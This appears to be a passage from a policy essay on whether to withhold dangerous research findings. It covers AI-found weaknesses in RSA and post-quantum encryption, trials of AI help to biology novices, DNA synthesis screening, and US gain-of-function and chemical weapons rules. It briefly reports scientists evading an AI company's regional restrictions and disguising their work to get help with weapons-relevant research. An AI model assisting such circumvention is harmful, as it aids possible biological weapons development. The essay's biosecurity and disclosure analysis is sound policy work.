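Hardly anyone gained from the two-month delay. Defenders need to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and Google plans to finish its own switch in 2029. The delay was about a twentieth of the time left until then. Defenders had also received the most useful information, the size of the quantum computer needed for an attack, on the first day.

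Withholding the circuits did little to hinder attackers, because they had no machine on which to run the attack. Anyone able to build a quantum computer with half a million qubits could presumably also hire someone to design the circuits. Secrecy would mainly hinder people who had access to such a machine but didn't know how to use it for codebreaking. No such people exist today, but they might someday if companies rent out large quantum computers.

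The secrecy limited people planning their defences, who could check Google's proof but could not study the circuit, improve it, or see whether its methods applied elsewhere. Trail of Bits argued that a zero-knowledge proof can show people that a fix is urgent but cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also use technical details. In Ivezic's view, the Inria design turned a claim into a result that others could reproduce.

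Gidney's conclusion that the benefits were negligible therefore seems fair for this case, but it is weaker as general advice. The leak did no immediate harm because the attack was unusable. The same two months might matter a great deal for a finding that someone could use the next day. Google's experiment tested how long a secret would last, but it could not test the effects of leaking a dangerous one.

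### Google DeepMind publishes its RSA results

Google DeepMind took a more open approach in November 2026. It and university cryptographers had used AI agents to study RSA, another widely used form of encryption, with old 1,024-bit keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that they put two papers online and does not mention any withheld findings.

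In the first paper, two AI agents repeated another group's September experiment, forging a digital signature without obtaining the private key. The earlier experiment took five months, while the agents finished in under four days, after writing about 33,500 lines of code and fixing the errors without human help. Much of that speed came from using up to 300,000 processor cores at once. The total computing work, which is a fairer comparison, fell by a factor of 3.5, from the equivalent of 1,380 years on one core to 391. Most of that saving came from better code and organisation, not from a new kind of attack.

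The second paper proposes a way to break RSA keys in bulk with less work. After shared preparation, which takes about as much work as breaking one key, each further key would take about a thirtieth as much work as before. The researchers calculated this saving from a mathematical model and have not implemented the method.

Publishing openly was easier to justify here than in March. Defenders already had a remedy, because NIST, the US standards agency, has long ruled out making new signatures with keys this short. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The forgery also requires about four billion requests to the system that signs documents, and the researchers ran it against a software stand-in for that system. Publication mainly hurts people who still depend on old equipment, and they have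 had years of warning.

The first paper is also the clearest evidence in these cases of what AI can do with a published experiment. The agents started with the same key and method as the earlier group, so they did not rediscover anything, but within weeks they substantially reduced the resources the attack required. A researcher who decides that an attack takes too many resources to be dangerous should therefore expect that requirement to fall soon after publication.

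### Anthropic and OpenAI keep their findings secret

Two weaknesses in encryption found by AI emerged within a week of each other in late 2026, but only one became public in detail. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards. It published the research. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

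Two days later, US security agencies revealed that AI companies had privately told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But on the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The agencies did not say which systems were affected or how badly.

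People speculated about the withheld findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online rumours that common forms of encryption had been completely broken and that banks might be vulnerable within days. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. By the weekend, a US official had said that people "don't need to hoard food."

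On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

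The contrast with Anthropic's published attack suggests that secrecy caused some of the alarm. Outside experts could read the published research and explain why it was impractical, but they could not examine the secret findings. The comparison is imperfect because the secret findings concern encryption that people rely on now, and would probably have frightened them more even if published.

Google had foreseen this problem in March and used its proof to address it. The joint statement includes no such proof. A proof might have calmed people by showing the limits of the weaknesses, but it would also have had to disclose what was weak and by how much. Google's experience suggests that rivals would have found that information very helpful.

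The companies do not seem to expect the secret to last indefinitely. They point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. If this secret lasted only as long as Google's, it would be out by February 5. It could last much longer, because the companies have not named the affected systems and outsiders have less information to work from. It could also come out sooner, because far more people are now looking and the best AI models are improving quickly.

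Two companies have found weaknesses of this kind within months. It is unclear from the joint statement whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third company could plausibly find them too. Outsiders cannot measure how close together the findings were because the discovery dates are missing. Withholding the dates may be sensible, because they could reveal how difficult the search was, but other researchers would need them to estimate how long such secrets last.

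The best argument for withholding in this case is that defenders can act without knowing the details. Linux maintainers have to understand a bug before they can fix it, but a bank can replace flawed encryption without knowing what the flaw is. A public warning with a clear instruction is enough for most organisations, although they have to trust the companies and the government about how urgent the change is.

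## Does knowing the finding bring anyone closer to causing harm?

Someone who learns of a software flaw can often exploit it from an ordinary computer. To use a dangerous finding in biology or chemistry, an attacker also needs materials, hands-on skill, testing, production at scale and a means of delivery. Withholding the finding reduces risk only if the attacker could manage all of that but lacks the information. Critics of the 2022 toxin search made this argument when they said a lack of new designs had never held anyone back.

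### Skill that nobody can write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the weapons scholar who found the toxin commentary alarmist, thinks the main barrier is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives two examples from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute designed two biological weapons and sent samples and extensive instructions to the production facilities, but staff there could not make either weapon until the designers came to help in person. In one case, adapting the instructions to the new site took three more years.

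Those staff were professionals with government backing and far more information than a journal article contains. If they failed, an amateur with a published paper seems unlikely to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some know-how is spread across a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Secret programmes usually start with little relevant expertise, and their precautions against detection make it harder for members to learn from one another.

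History can't settle the question for people with AI, though, because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is some of what the visiting Soviet designers did. In June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter about this danger. They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode" (quoted in Ossoff, 2026, a US senator's letter to the White House).

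Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong. Even correct advice is only more written information, which doesn't give them the skill to carry it out. Experts can judge the advice better but still have to check it in the laboratory. She accepts that scientists working side by side can explain some of their know-how, but regards this as only one of several kinds of tacit knowledge. New tools also require new expertise, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her views for a podcast.

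Several of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in 2026 independently concluded that the model helped most where they knew least. One cautioned that this might partly be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising mistakes outside their own field.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people five tasks that together resembled laboratory work with viruses. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time without the usual safety filters.

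AI made no clear difference to the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

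The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Participants' experience fits the view that skill is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including AI models, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier use of AI did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check this.

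Other results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view less well. More than half of the internet-only group passed a task that experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Nine untrained people also completed the core tasks within eight weeks, so some unwritten skills are easier to acquire alone than experts assumed. But the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry a whole project through. We can therefore infer very little from the completion rates about anyone's chance of producing a weapon.

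### Trials on paper and on screen

Other researchers have tested planning and computer work, which are cheaper to study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts wrote attack plans and specialists graded them. Anthropic had biologists with PhD-level training write a laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task. Before releasing a new model, the AI company Reflection gave novices a planning exercise, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

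| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | AI or internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 people with slight training | AI or internet search | No material improvement |
| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists | Two AI models or internet only | Significantly better with the newer model than with the internet alone, but no complete protocol |
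| Reflection | About 20 novices | Two AI models | Median score of zero in both groups |

Zhang and colleagues' participants used AI models of roughly the same generation as the laboratory volunteers did, but they seem to have benefited far more. The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures differed, but the contrast suggests that AI helps novices answer questions about biology more than it helps them do laboratory work. On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, novices with AI even beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison is rough because the experts worked under separate conditions, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

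The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people who learned to use the models well might gain more than these participants did, at least on this kind of task.

Amazon's result is harder to interpret because Gupta and colleagues set a strict test for a "material" improvement. AI had to raise scores by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting a plan from scratch and for people revising one, and both differences had to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Plans in one of the four areas tested, radiological weapons, met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards to the model and reported that these plans no longer met the standard when it was retested. The biology plans did not meet it, but AI could still have improved them by a smaller amount. Specialists also had to judge how likely each plan was to work, since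 nobody could ethically test one.

Anthropic's trial gives the clearest sign of change between models. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those using the newer Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The best protocols still contained two. The groups were small, and the internet-only group had six people. Anthropic also stressed that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

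In a separate exercise, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged none of the plans both likely to succeed and substantially improved by the AI. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes this weakness, which here affected people with advanced training.

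Reflection's trial, published in November 2026, adds little. Eight of the ten novices using one model and nine of the ten using the other scored zero. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either model helped. It suggests that a beginner with a recent model can still fail completely at planning, but this is uncertain with so few participants.

### Experts in the laboratory remain untested

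None of these trials tested experienced scientists in a laboratory with and without AI. This is a serious omission because experts already have much of the skill that novices lack and can recognise more of an AI's mistakes. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such an expert might benefit much more than an undergraduate who has never used the equipment.

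Researchers have not tested teams over a whole project either, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that integrating the stages is one of the hardest parts of weapons development. The laboratory trial is also out of date, since its participants mostly used models released before August 2025. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company's newer model outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, not a laboratory trial, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit.

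The tests also need to improve. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that many had too few participants or no comparison group. They argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a safety trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also recommend reporting results both with and without strict statistical corrections, which can hide real risks. By that standard, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a model is safe. A company claiming its model is safe would have to show that any benefit to attackers falls below a limit set in advance.

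### Five cases of worrying research

Trials can show what volunteers can do, but not who wants this help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used its models for biological research that could support weapons development. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had disguised what they were working on. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to them, though in one case the users regained access within days.

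The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not accuse any of them of intending harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. All five projects had possible medical or defensive uses. In one of the toxin cases, the stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic based its concern on combinations of evidence, such as a civilian grant application for work at a military institute.

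AI's contribution varied. In one virus project, Anthropic judged that its models had mainly given clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. Its safeguards had limited the researcher to older, weaker models. In another, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. That could save a scientist a lot of time, but it isn't evidence that the experiments would work or that the scientist could not have written the application alone.

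The cases do not show that anyone built a weapon or tried to. Anthropic said they were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" resulting from its models, and it chose them because they were unusual. When it examined 30 days of use linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its judgements without the details it withheld.

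If Anthropic's account is accurate, the cases show that skilled people with institutional support are doing research of this kind and will take some trouble to get AI's help with it. One group probably had the relevant virus samples already. These scientists have overcome many of the obstacles that stop novices, so getting a single missing finding could help them more than it would help a novice. But they can also run their own experiments, so withholding the finding might not delay them for long.

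### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some barriers work even when everyone has read the finding, because they control access to a physical product. For example, many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can use software to check each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and can verify who the customer is.

Secrecy can even weaken the screening of DNA orders. Screening software has to recognise a sequence as dangerous, so a researcher who keeps a new hazard secret may also be keeping it from the people who maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Coordinated disclosure would avoid this. However, screening DNA orders does not directly address hazardous chemicals, and it would not have stopped anyone from making the molecules proposed in the 2022 search.

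In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. Private groups developed the first software in the mid-2000s, after scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The government later required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

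The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main requirements. People and institutions that receive federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use government-verified screening software, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that the software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under government-verified conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

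The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious gap because the policy relies mostly on the threat of losing a grant, which does not deter people who have none. Some suppliers may voluntarily screen every customer, but they have to compete with firms that don't pay for the extra screening. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress's approval.

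NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier and have the government test the software against AI-designed sequences. Bills in both houses would require wider screening. The AI executives' open letter called for mandatory screening, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it. Industries rarely ask to be regulated, but a rule for everyone would remove the disadvantage that careful firms now face.

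### Novices, experts and states

Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that the benefit of withholding a finding depends partly on whether an attacker could use it. Suppose that withholding cuts a malicious person's chance of getting the finding from 100% to 50%. A novice might have a one in 10,000 chance of overcoming the other barriers to causing harm, and an expert one in 100. Withholding then lowers the novice's chance of causing harm by one in 20,000 and the expert's by one in 200. These numbers are only illustrative, but they make the reduction in risk from one expert equal to the reduction from 100 novices.

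Withholding a finding is therefore most likely to slow trained people with access to a laboratory, especially if they lack the time or resources to repeat the original research. This applies mainly to laboratory results, which routine search cannot reproduce. It is an inference from what experts already have, since no trial has measured how much a published finding or an AI model helps them.

Withholding does less to stop novices today, because the other barriers stop nearly all of them. That could change if AI gets better at teaching practical skills. If AI raised a novice's chance of overcoming those barriers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, withholding each piece of information would be ten times as valuable, provided that the same AI could not supply the information too. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100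 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within three years. They saw the main threat as AI making such weapons more accessible to less-skilled people and states. The trials don't yet show this effect for novices in the laboratory, but they mostly tested models that are now old.

States with established research programmes are the hardest to slow by withholding findings. They can hire specialists, repeat experiments and perhaps steal unpublished work, so a missing paper probably delays them and costs them money without stopping them. A state that is only beginning may lack expertise as well as information. It would then be more like the Soviet factory staff, who had the instructions but still needed the designers.

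## Do dual-use research rules cover results produced by a computer?

Governments have mostly regulated the laboratory work that turns a finding into something dangerous, rather than the finding itself. In the United States, dual-use rules apply to federally funded research on microbes and biological toxins. The newest version, dated July 20, 2026, barely applies to purely computational work, and no version since 2012 has covered synthetic chemicals like those in the 2022 toxin search. The Chemical Weapons Convention does cover such chemicals, but its restrictions depend on why someone makes or keeps them, and it has no rules on publishing.

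### US rules from 2012 to 2025

The first government-wide policy appeared on March 29, 2012, during the dispute over the two H5N1 influenza papers. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded or carried out, but HHS, the US health department, describes its scope as narrow, covering 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for identifying such projects. Universities could also review other research, as ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* notes, but federal oversight would not extend to it.

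A short list is easy to apply because a scientist can see at once whether a project involves a listed agent. It works poorly for software that proposes things nobody has listed. By October 2022, the government's biosecurity advisory board had begun to consider this problem, and its discussions included programs that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster, The New York Times reported (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

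In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy. According to the National Institutes of Health, it would cover every agent and toxin on the government's main control list and most other microbes in the two highest risk groups. The policy also added separate rules for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It addressed computational research only in a closing section of voluntary guidance. There, the government encouraged institutions to oversee any such research, whoever paid for it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. It also asked them to consider whether the work should go ahead and how to share its results and datasets responsibly.

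The 2024 policy came closer than any other US policy to advising researchers on what to do with a hazardous computational result, but it never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to start on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On May 5, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for following it. The replacement was due in early September 2025 and came more than ten months late.

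### The July 2026 policy

The new policy covers lead scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funding, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. Institutions with federal funding must check all their life-science research, including projects that private donors pay for, and report any worrying projects to their main federal funder every year. The ban applies only to federal money, and the U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would take new legislation. It "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to set up similar checks, and warned that not doing so could count against them if they later applied for funding.

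The policy bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism or virus a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. Work with a biological agent falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making the agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

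The definition of those consequences adds that they "could include an information hazard", which brings Bostrom's term into federal research policy. Read literally, the definition means an experiment could count as dangerous because of what its results would teach people, even if nothing could escape from the laboratory. Scientists must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they assess their own proposals. The policy does not define any of these terms or give an example, so it is hard to know how much difference they will make.

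Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it only after a review. The scientist and a university committee first weigh its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to a single review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency then decides. The policy calls the body an "independent third party", although federal agencies set it up and its members include officials. The body can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern.

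An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of new life-science funding. A scientist whose project may have crossed into the banned category must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours, and failing to recognise an unexpected result of this kind can bring the same penalties. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain its money dishonestly, so a false declaration could cost far more than the grant.

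### What "not prohibited" means for computational work

The policy has two sentences on computational research. It applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify a dangerous biological agent on the basis of computational research. But purely computational research is "not prohibited", even when its aim is to design a new kind of agent, unless an "entity of concern" takes part.

An entity of concern is a foreign institution or person that the government considers a security risk. The term also covers any research conducted in a "country of concern". A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes the effect as a ban on federal funding for researchers in China and certain other countries. A US team can therefore use a federal grant to design a new form of a pathogen on a computer, but not with a partner in one of those countries.

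The exception depends on who takes part, not on how dangerous the design is, so it makes little sense as a way to control information. If the team finished the work alone and published it, the excluded partner could read the same design in a journal.

Computational work is "not prohibited" under the policy, but it isn't entirely exempt. The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics and drug research, and institutions have to check all of it. A computational biologist at a university with federal funding will probably still have to declare that a project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. This should usually be easy, since the category requires work "with a biological agent" and a program contains none. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* likewise describes the policy as applying when researchers plan to create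 or modify an agent that resulted from in silico work. In *Five Things*, the biodefence commentator mattsbiodefense (2026) considered the exemption for computational work the most important part of the policy.

There are good reasons to apply the rules only to laboratory work. A prediction can't infect anyone, most predictions are never tested, and reviewing every biological model would burden much harmless research. The administration also wants more of this research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. And if a lack of practical skill stops most would-be attackers, it is reasonable to check the laboratory work that requires that skill.

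The policy relies on the people who design an agent asking a US funder for money to make it. If they publish the design and someone else makes it privately or abroad, the review body never receives a proposal. The policy is therefore weakest when a computational result is public and its readers are unknown to the people who produced it. Under the 2024 guidance, institutions were at least asked to consider how to share such results. In its place, the White House will convene a group of officials to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, with no deadline and no stated power to act on its findings.

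### Journals can decide for themselves

The policy is just as mild about publication. Journals "should consider establishing review procedures" for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than others. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Even these suggestions don't cover a paper on synthetic molecules that a program predicts to be toxic, because it doesn't concern a biological agent. On its page for the policy, the U.S. government states that the policy is "not intended to impede" researchers' ability to conduct or publish research.

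A funded scientist may have less freedom to publish than the journal does. The plan for reducing a project's risks can include telling publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript, along with "other information sharing management". Following the plan is a condition of the grant, so an author who breaks it by publishing a paper could lose funding, even if the journal was free to print it. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, a broad instruction with no explanation of what it covers.

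These conditions provide an option between classifying research and publishing it without restriction, which the Reagan administration's 1985 policy lacked. Officials and scientists agree on the limits before the research is funded, when scientists have less at stake in publishing. This works for foreseeable hazards, but it does little about a result no one expected, and it doesn't bind someone who reaches the same result without a grant.

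### Would the rules have covered the 2022 toxin search?

US dual-use rules did not cover the search when Urbina ran it in 2021, and they would not cover it now. The policies then in force applied to experiments with 15 listed agents and toxins. The company did no experiments, and its software proposed chemicals that were not on that list, so the policies would not have required a review even if federal grants had paid for the work.

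The search falls outside the 2026 policy for two reasons. First, it was purely computational, and its Swiss and British partners were almost certainly not entities of concern. Second, the policy's definition of a biological agent includes microorganisms, infectious material, their components and "biologically derived toxins". That covers a poison from a plant or a bacterium, but not a small synthetic molecule with no biological source, however deadly. So even if the company had made its molecules, the policy's ban would not have applied, although other laws would have.

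The policy is less clear about a toxin that software designs by altering a natural one. Such a toxin might count as "biologically derived" because it was modeled on a natural toxin, or it might not because no organism ever made it. The policy takes its definition of biological agents from a US criminal statute, but its wording on toxins is narrower than the statute's, which covers any "recombinant or synthesized molecule" whatever its origin. Officials may have wanted to leave chemistry out of the policy, but the narrower wording makes it uncertain whether designed proteins are covered, and software is improving quickly at designing them.

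The definition is also wide in places, covering microorganisms and infectious material that can harm a human, an animal, a plant "or other living organism". Read literally, it includes the AI-designed bacteriophages that researchers hope to use as medicines, because they kill bacteria. Designing them on a computer is not prohibited. A federal grant proposal to make new ones would need checking against the seven outcomes, and would presumably pass because the work is unlikely to cause serious harm to society. The same check could end in a ban for software-designed changes to a virus that infects people.

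In August, NIH (2026) proposed a separate biosafety policy that would cover toxins as well as microbes and genetically modified organisms. It would apply to biomedical research "in laboratory settings", so it would not cover running a program on an office computer.

### Critics, defenders and missing guidance

The policy's defenders stress that the government has finally set a firm limit. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. There is also a good argument for judging research by its possible outcomes instead of by a list. If software proposes a microbe that has never existed, it won't be on any list, but the people who want to make it can still be asked what it might do.

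Many scientists dislike how vague the policy is. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is telling because he has long argued for tighter controls. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the intention was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should be "investing in facilities and training" to make the work safe.

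The 2025 order gives some support to the worry about overreach. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects paused under it concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some others involved antibodies. The pauses came before the new review process, which might allow many of the projects to resume. The policy also tries to limit overreach by excluding outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Still, a scientist who could face a five-year funding ban has a strong incentive to declare more than necessary or choose a safer subject, and that caution will mostly affect laboratory work.

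Agencies are supposed to clear up much of this in detailed guidance, but the policy's introduction gives them 180 days to issue it, while a later section gives them 120. It is also unclear when the period starts, because the document is dated July 20 but the White House released it on July 28.

| Step | Time allowed | Counting from July 20 | Counting from July 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the review body | 90 days | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
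| Issue guidance (later section) | 120 days | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
| Issue guidance (introduction) | 180 days | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |

Press reports differ on the effective date for the same reason. CIDRAP and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) both put the expected date in mid-November, which fits 120 days from the date on the document. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), written for a federation of biology societies, counts the 120 days from the policy's release. NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), also uses the 120-day figure.

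In late September, scientists were still waiting for implementation guidance. CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a training session on September 28, was intended to explain the policy "prior to the issuance of implementation guidance". Both 120-day dates have since passed, but an agency that relies on the introduction has until January. The delay affects scientists whose work stopped in 2025, because under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* their projects stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

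### Chemicals and the treaty that judges purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, covers the substances that US dual-use policy leaves out. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The definition applies to all such chemicals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

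This rule still applies when software proposes new molecules. The treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, which mainly determine what factories and laboratories must declare and what inspectors visit. A new poison that is not on the schedules would therefore be banned as a weapon, but inspectors might not learn of it.

The 2022 search did not produce a chemical weapon in this sense. The company made no chemicals, and it ran the search to warn an arms-control conference, which is close to the protective work the treaty permits. A different intent could change that answer even at the design stage, because the treaty bans developing chemical weapons as well as making them. A state programme that used the same software to choose its next weapon would violate the treaty before it made any chemicals, though outsiders would have difficulty proving it.

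Purpose is a much less useful test for deciding what to publish. A well-meaning author and the journal both have a lawful purpose. The treaty forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans, and requires them to apply these prohibitions to individuals through criminal law. Someone who gave a list of poisons to a known terrorist would risk prosecution. Publishing the same list for curious colleagues would be harder to prosecute, even if it helped the terrorist just as much. Biology has a similar gap because the biological weapons treaty and US criminal law ban agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, according to the Federal Register (2014).

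The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on AI in 2025. Part of this work concerns how AI could help inspectors and laboratories detect banned activity. The board can only advise, and member states would have to agree on any new obligation. The OPCW can explain to chemists how their tools might be misused, as the Spiez conferences did for Ekins and Urbina, but it has no power to review their papers.

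### Rules outside the United States

The WHO's 2022 framework on responsible use of the life sciences covers more than any of the US policies, but nobody has to follow it. It defines dual-use research by the knowledge, methods or products that people could misuse, so a computational result can qualify without any laboratory work. It gives responsibilities to funders, institutions, publishers and governments, and leaves each country to decide how to carry them out. That December, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) described the framework in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* as a reminder that many countries still lacked awareness of the problem and the structures to govern it.

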